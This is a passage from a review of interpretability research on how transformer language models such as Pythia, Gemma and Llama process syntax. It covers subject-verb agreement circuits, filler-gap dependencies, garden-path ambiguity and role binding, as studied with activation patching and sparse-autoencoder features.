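Autoencoders could also exaggerate the asymmetry, for example by treating singular as the baseline because it is more common. Ordinary MLP neurons provide better evidence for it. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) found neurons in Pythia-1b that were highly active at plural subjects but only about as active at singular subjects as at words that are not nouns.

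Finlayson and colleagues had found that GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb more strongly after a plural subject. They suggested that it treats plural verbs, not singular ones, as the default, since English adds an ending only to the singular. A plural default for verbs is compatible with a singular default for nouns, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found a singular default for verbs too. The choice of verbs may explain part of the conflict. Finlayson and colleagues used verbs such as "approve", whose plural form is also the infinitive and may be more likely in general. Yao and colleagues used "is", "was" and "has" with their plurals, and very early in training their models always preferred the singular.

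### How late the number moves

Yao and colleagues traced agreement in Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers, with sentences like "The guard near the doctors". They also count layers from 0. Their results put the same steps at these depths in the two models, using the tokens of the park sentence:

| Step | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | Pythia-1b (16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Plural marked at "men" | Embedding and layer 0 | Neurons in layers 1–12 |
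| Number carried to "park" | Layers 4 and 5 | Mainly layer 13 |
| Verb chosen at "park" | Layer 5 and output | Layers 14 and 15 |

For Pythia-1b, they reduced the process to ten neurons at the subject, one attention head in layer 13 and eight neurons at the final position. To test this circuit, they copied its activations from the sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, which moved the preference between the verbs 83 per cent of the way. Replacing the activations with their averages removed 78 per cent of the preference for the right verb. Using all the MLPs in the same layers and positions, together with the head, raised these figures only slightly, to 88 and 83 per cent, with about 6,000 times as many neurons.

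The head alone accounted for about two thirds of the preference on either test. A single direction in its 256-dimensional output accounted for slightly more, about 71 per cent. The model has apparently reduced grammatical number to close to a single value by the time this information moves out of the noun's position.

About twice as much of the same head's effect came from the subject as from the preposition after it. This fits the route through "in" that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in the smaller model. Agreement also uses a weaker head in layer 15, and Yao and colleagues do not claim their circuit is complete. They chose some of its neurons by hand, but the circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, where copying its activations moved the model's preference between singular and plural verbs 82 per cent of the way. The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb.

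The layer where the transfer happens depends partly on chance during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1b already chose the right verb in both sentences of a pair 99 per cent of the time, but two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information about grammatical number. The head in layer 13 had taken over by step 18,000, with little change in accuracy. In ten versions of Pythia-410m (24 layers) trained from different random starts, the leading head at the end of training was always in layers 16 to 23, on average 83 per cent of the way through the model. In six of the ten, the leading head had changed during training.

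Late transfer therefore seems typical of these models, even though the particular head involved is not. In Agarwal's patching experiments, the identity of entities also reached the final position well past the middle of the model.

### What the embedding already supplies

These results make it more likely that marking a noun as plural needs no early syntax. Solinsky and Pakhomov changed the verb by altering features in the embedding, before any layer had run. Their layer 0 features also depend only on the embedding, because Pythia's first MLP effectively acts as a second embedding table.

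Yao and colleagues found that ablating attention at the subject had a negligible effect on agreement. The MLPs there pass on and amplify information about grammatical number that came with the noun. Ablating the first MLP seriously impaired agreement, which they think may mean that it constructs the number feature. But ablating it could also damage nearly everything else the model represents about the noun. Under either explanation, the model would be determining the noun's number without using the rest of the sentence.

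The embedding cannot explain the later steps, because "park" is the same token in both sentences and only attention can carry the subject's number to that position. The model must also select the right noun. At the end of training, Pythia-1b got both sentences right in 94.8 per cent of pairs, although half of the distracting nouns were plural. Its few errors involved distractors whose number was opposite to the subject's. Copying the nearest noun's number would have failed on every pair, because the distractor is the same in both sentences.

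A model could find the subject of "The men in the park" by always choosing the first noun. Yao and colleagues also tested sentences that began with phrases such as "At the office", which put another noun before the subject. They report that the circuit held under most such changes, which makes a simple first-noun rule less likely, at least in Pythia-1b.

To test whether early layers process syntax at the noun itself, researchers would need a noun with the same singular and plural form. For example, "sheep" has the same embedding in "This sheep in the park is" and "These sheep in the park are". If patching the activation at "sheep" after an early layer changed the predicted verb, attention must already have brought the number from "this" or "these". Solinsky and Pakhomov mention "One deer" as a case where a model would need context, but their experiments, like those of Yao and colleagues and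 Finlayson and colleagues, changed the form of the noun.

### Number in other languages

English marks number on very few verb forms, so a model might handle number in a way specific to English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same features for number, gender and tense across 23 languages. They examined only layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B.

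They trained a probe for each concept in each language and found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced it. Up to half of these features were shared between languages, and the overlap was greater for concepts found in many languages, such as number. Different grammatical concepts shared an average of 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features. In Llama, removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent.

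Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether the models themselves use these features by changing one at a time while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change a translation's number, tense or gender, though for some concepts it often failed. They usually had to raise the features far above their normal values, and some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the text.

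The probes also summed the states of all the tokens in a sentence, so they could detect that a plural occurred somewhere, but not which noun was plural or whether its number had reached the verb. The study tested only one layer, so it cannot show where in the model the shared features first appear.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how information about the subject reaches the verb in 29 languages. They tested six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 28 to 42 layers. Their prompts asked for a verb form, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". They patched every attention head from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another and measured how far each patch restored the right ending. Within each model, they then mapped the important heads for each language and correlated the maps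 across languages.

Across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. It varied by contrast:

| Change of pronoun | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| "I" to "you" (singular) | 0.69 |
| "I" to "he" | 0.60 |
| "They" to "he" | 0.56 |
| "He" to "they" | 0.54 |
| "They" to "we" | 0.50 |

The correlations for "he" and "they", which isolate number, were slightly below the average. Correlations varied widely between pairs of languages, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Languages whose verbs don't change in these contrasts, such as Chinese and Swedish, resembled the others much less on a related measure.

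In all six models, the map for English was closer to the maps for languages with verb endings when the prompt required the "-s" of "he speaks" than when the verb needed no ending. The similarity between maps therefore depends at least partly on whether the model has to produce an ending, not only on how alike the two languages are in general.

The method has limits for tracing number through a sentence. Gidi and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their results leave out any contribution from the MLPs. They compared which heads mattered, but not how deep those heads were. The pronoun also came right before the verb, so when the whole verb is a single token, the model predicts it from the pronoun's position and number information doesn't have to move between positions. The prompts also had no second noun, like "park", for the model to ignore.

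## Who did what, and to which gap: patching sentence structure

A noun's form usually shows whether it is singular or plural, so the early layers have little to work out about the noun itself for agreement. Other grammatical relations have no such marker. In "I know what the chef cooked", "what" is the object of "cooked", although it comes three words before the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "cooked" the gap. If "that" replaces "what", there is no filler, and "dinner" can follow "cooked". With "what", "dinner" can't follow, even though the words just before the verb are the same.

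A garden-path sentence at first suggests one structure but turns out to have another. Most people read "After the politician signed the bill" as saying that the politician signed the bill, and expect a comma next. If the next word is "was", then "the bill" is the subject of a new clause and "signed" has no object.

Word order can also be misleading about who did what. "The linguist will see the student" and its passive, "The student will be seen by the linguist", describe the same event but mention the two people in opposite order.

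### How a filler reaches the verb

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the components that connect fillers to gaps. They used seven constructions, each with a matching version that has no filler:

| Construction | With a filler | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | The man knows who the teacher liked | The man knows that the teacher liked |
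| Question after "wonder" | The boy wondered who the doctor admired | The boy wondered if the doctor admired |
| Direct question | Then, who did the girl choose | Then, did the girl choose |
| Relative clause | The customer who the lady sounded like | The customer and the lady sounded like |
| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared | It was clear that the boss scared |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the dancer is listening to | That the dancer is listening to |
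| Topicalisation | Actually, the kid the guest hated | Actually, the guest hated |

After "The man knows who the teacher liked", the sentence can end. With "that", it needs an object such as "her". Kumon and Yanaka copied hidden states, attention outputs, MLP outputs and the outputs of single heads from one version into the other. For a patch into the "that" sentence, the usual score is

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p(\text{her})}{p(\text{full stop})} + \ln\frac{p^{*}(\text{full stop})}{p^{*}(\text{her})}$$

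where $p$ is a probability before the patch and $p^{*}$ the same probability after it. If "her" is ten times as likely as the full stop before the patch and a tenth as likely afterwards, the score is 2.3 + 2.3 = 4.6. A patch with no effect scores 0. Kumon and Yanaka used a variant that gives the same average for these sentences.

In Pythia 1B (16 layers, counted from 0), the process looked much the same for all seven constructions. Early MLPs mattered at the filler. Two heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9 then carried information to the last word, where patching the hidden state became much more effective around layer 7. Later MLPs turned the information into a prediction. The same three heads stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, but prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" gave a different pattern.

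Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the early MLPs encode the filler's grammatical role. The evidence for this step is weak because the two versions differ at that word, so their embeddings there already differ. The evidence for the transfer is much better because the last word is the same in both versions.

Kumon and Yanaka also applied the method to "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context, such as "no" in "No student has liked any". They found no single process shared by the eight contexts they studied. The important components varied, and in some contexts the information moved earlier. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words depend on meaning as well as structure.

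Larger Pythia models and two sizes of Gemma 3 also used a common process for the seven filler-gap constructions, and models with more layers carried it out in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers and differ only in vector size, gave similar results, so depth seems to matter more than width.

The process also developed at different speeds for different constructions. In Pythia 1B, the scores for embedded questions after "know" had nearly reached their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the scores for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. Pseudo-clefts are much rarer. A set of 16,622 sentences from the web contained six of them and 308 embedded questions. In both constructions, scores rose faster in the earlier layers than in the later ones.

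To test whether the three heads matter outside the original prompts, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by up to 1.5. Accuracy on the filler-gap sentences in BLiMP rose or stayed the same, including on types of gap absent from those prompts. It also rose on sentences that test other kinds of syntax, such as agreement across an intervening noun. They think these heads may handle structural relations in general. Amplifying random heads would be a useful control. When they amplified the corresponding heads in a chat version of Gemma 3 1B, accuracy on a test of whether one sentence implies another rose only from 52.3 to 54.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

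### Shared heads and shared directions

Two constructions could use the same heads to carry different information. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested the information itself, using three Pythia models. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a single direction $a$ in the hidden states and patches only along it:

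$$\tilde{b} = b + a\,a^{\top}(s - b)$$

Here $b$ is the state in the sentence without a filler, $s$ is the state at the same place in the sentence with one, and $a$ has length 1. Training adjusts $a$ until the patched model predicts what should follow a filler. Boguraev and colleagues trained the direction $a$ on all constructions but one and tested it on the one left out.

The direction worked far better on the held-out constructions than on two controls: subject-verb agreement, and a task with the same output words in which the choice depended only on the verb. The models therefore seem to use a similar representation across constructions to track that a filler has not yet been matched to its gap.

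The similarity has limits. At the verb in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, including the construction in training made no significant difference to the score, which averaged 9.1. But the score was about 4.3 points higher when the training and test fillers were both people or both things. Standard accounts of grammar don't explain this difference. It may arise because the sentences contrast the full stop with "him" for people and "it" for things, so the direction may partly reflect which pronoun to avoid.

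A direction trained on one-clause sentences also transferred poorly to longer ones, such as "Who did the nurse say that the man liked". It worked on the opening words, where a left-to-right model has no evidence yet of a second clause. The effect dropped at "say" and recovered only gradually, though it was clearly above chance at the final verb.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the test on a 12-layer model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is very rare:

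| Direction trained on | Score on questions | Score on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalisation | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The transfer was partial. It was stronger from the rare construction to the common one, although Boguraev and colleagues had found that mechanisms tend to transfer from common constructions to rare ones. This asymmetry disappeared with further training. For both questions and topicalisation, the effects were weak after 10 million tokens and became strong only after about 50 million.

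Kumon and Yanaka object that a trained direction can fit the vocabulary of its training sentences. In their tests, such directions did much worse on sentences with new words, while ordinary patching gave similar results for old and new words. This weakens the evidence from all the trained directions, especially since Boguraev and colleagues used similar words and outputs across constructions. But overfitting to one construction would make transfer to another less likely, so it doesn't easily explain the transfer Boguraev and colleagues found. Ordinary patching is the better guide to which layers matter, because in Kumon and Yanaka's comparison the trained directions made the later layers look more important than patching did.

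### Two readings at once

When a model reaches "bill" in "After the politician signed the bill", it has to predict the next word without knowing which structure is right. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked whether it settles on one structure or keeps both. They studied Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Gemma-2-2b (26 layers) with two kinds of sentence:

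| Beginning | If the last noun is the object | If it is the subject of a new clause |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | comma | was |
| The guitarist knew the song | full stop | was |

Both models preferred the comma in the first kind and "was" in the second.

To find what drives these preferences, Hanna and Mueller used features from sparse autoencoders. Pythia's autoencoders have 32,768 features each, too many to switch off one at a time, so they estimated each feature's effect as

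$$\text{effect} \approx z \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation and $m$ the difference between the probabilities of the two continuations. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the slope over ten steps between zero and the actual activation.

For Pythia they kept 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences, and labelled each by hand. Most were word detectors in the embeddings or the first two layers, and many of these, such as one that responded only to "the", had no obvious bearing on sentence structure. Features for sentence structure appeared in layers 3 to 5, counting from 0. One responded to the subjects of embedded clauses, one to objects, and one to places where a subordinate clause could end.

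They then forced the structural features on or off. Turning on the subject features at "bill", turning off the object features and changing the clause-end features made Pythia prefer "was". Changing the same number of random features did nothing. The result held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each kind. In Gemma, the equivalent intervention on "knew" sentences made the full stop more likely than "was", but the full stop's probability was still only 0.4 per cent, so nearly all the probability had gone to other words. A strong intervention can remove a preference without giving the model a coherent alternative reading.

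The selected features also make up only part of the mechanism. If they were all of it, keeping only them would reproduce the model's preference exactly, for a score of 1. In Pythia the scores were 0.20 for "knew" sentences and 3.48 for "signed" sentences, where the selection had apparently missed many features that favour the comma. In Gemma they were 0.07 and 0.23.

On the ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. Probes trained to identify the grammatical link between verb and noun also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models represent both readings. The probes are the weaker evidence, because they often gave some probability to the impossible reading of unambiguous sentences. However, the probes and the model relied on some of the same features. In layers 3 and 4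 of Pythia, 35 to 45 per cent of the features that affected the model's choice were also among those that most affected the probe.

The model doesn't seem to reuse these features later. Gemma correctly answered 83 per cent of yes-or-no questions about completed "knew" sentences and 71 per cent of those about "signed" sentences. Almost none of the features behind its answers had also shaped its reading, and changing the earlier features had little effect on its answers. Many of the features that mattered simply favoured "yes" or "no".

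### Who saw whom

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, patched a prompt that pairs an active sentence with a passive one: "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The right answer is "linguist", but in the other prompt an actor sees the student, so the answer is "actor". They patched the state at one token and layer at a time in OLMo-2-13B (40 layers), Qwen3-8B (36) and GPT-OSS-20B (24).

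The patch worked at the subject of the first sentence in early layers and at the final position in late layers. The early result is unavoidable because the prompts differ at that subject. The shift to the final position matches the earlier results for names and countries.

This result does not show that the model worked out who saw whom. The student appears in both sentences, so a model could answer correctly by picking the person not yet mentioned in the second, without understanding the passive. A stricter test would use the same two people in both prompts and swap their roles, so that only the sentence structure determines the answer.

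Zhang and McCoy also propose a formula for how models store roles. (They use "filler" more broadly, for any word that occupies a role.) Each word has a vector $f$, each role such as subject or object has a vector $r$, and the hidden state is roughly

$$h = W\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i + c$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, $W$ is a learned matrix and $c$ a constant. To turn the linguist into the actor, they added only the difference that the formula predicts:

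$$W\big((f_{\text{actor}} - f_{\text{linguist}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

Patches built this way had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models. But the role is "subject" in every case, so the formula needs only one learned vector per occupation, and a model with no separate representation of roles could produce the same result.

Words in new roles provide better evidence. Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to three models that turn whole sentences into vectors, leaving out certain combinations of word and role, such as "professor" as a subject. The formula still captured 95 per cent of the variation in sentences with those combinations, compared with 97 per cent in others. This suggests that a word in these models keeps much of its representation when its role changes. They did not run this test on the three models they patched.

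### Early meaning and later structure

In Pythia 1B, the filler reaches the verb through the eighth and tenth of 16 layers. These layers are at or just past the halfway point, though Kumon and Yanaka describe them as early to middle. The same model carries a subject's number to the verb mainly in its fourteenth layer, so even one model handles different parts of grammar at different depths. The structural features for garden-path sentences are in the second half of Pythia-70M. That model has only six layers, which leaves little room between early and late, but Gemma-2-2b showed a similar order, with word detectors in its first three layers and structural features higher up.

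The early layers contribute to these relations mainly by processing the individual words. The middle layers then connect those words, which agrees with the BERT probes that recovered whole sentence trees best near the middle layers. These findings don't support the idea that early layers finish processing syntax before later layers start processing meaning.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) challenges that idea by changing a word while keeping its grammatical role the same. Poonia and Jain told Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, to answer multiple-choice questions as a particular kind of student, such as "good", "bad" or "Asian". The two prompts in each comparison differed only in that word. Poonia and Jain took questions that the model answered correctly with one word and wrongly with the other, and patched components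 from the correct run into the wrong one.

Early MLPs (layers 1 to 3, counted from 1) and middle attention layers (9 to 11) had the largest effects. In the first layer, patching the MLP at the changed word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every token. This MLP had no direct effect on the output, so later layers must have passed on its contribution. Swapping "good" for "sharp", which means nearly the same in this context, had a noticeably smaller effect than most other swaps. The early and middle peaks also appeared in Llama 3.2 3B, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B had two further peaks, in its first attention layer and its eighteenth MLP.

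Poonia and Jain conclude that early MLPs process meaning as well as syntax. Overall, the probability of the right answer was only about 0.3 percentage points lower for negative student personas than for positive ones, and the patching used only questions where the word had changed the answer. Still, "good" and "bad" differ in meaning, and the early MLPs clearly pass that difference on. The athletes' names are stronger evidence for the same conclusion, because facts about the athletes emerge in early MLPs.

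Much of the meaning in the persona experiment may come from the word itself. "Good" and "bad" have different embeddings, and the first MLP may only convert that difference into a form that later layers can use. Showing that early MLPs also compute meaning from context would require testing the same word after different text, as in the proposed test with "sheep".
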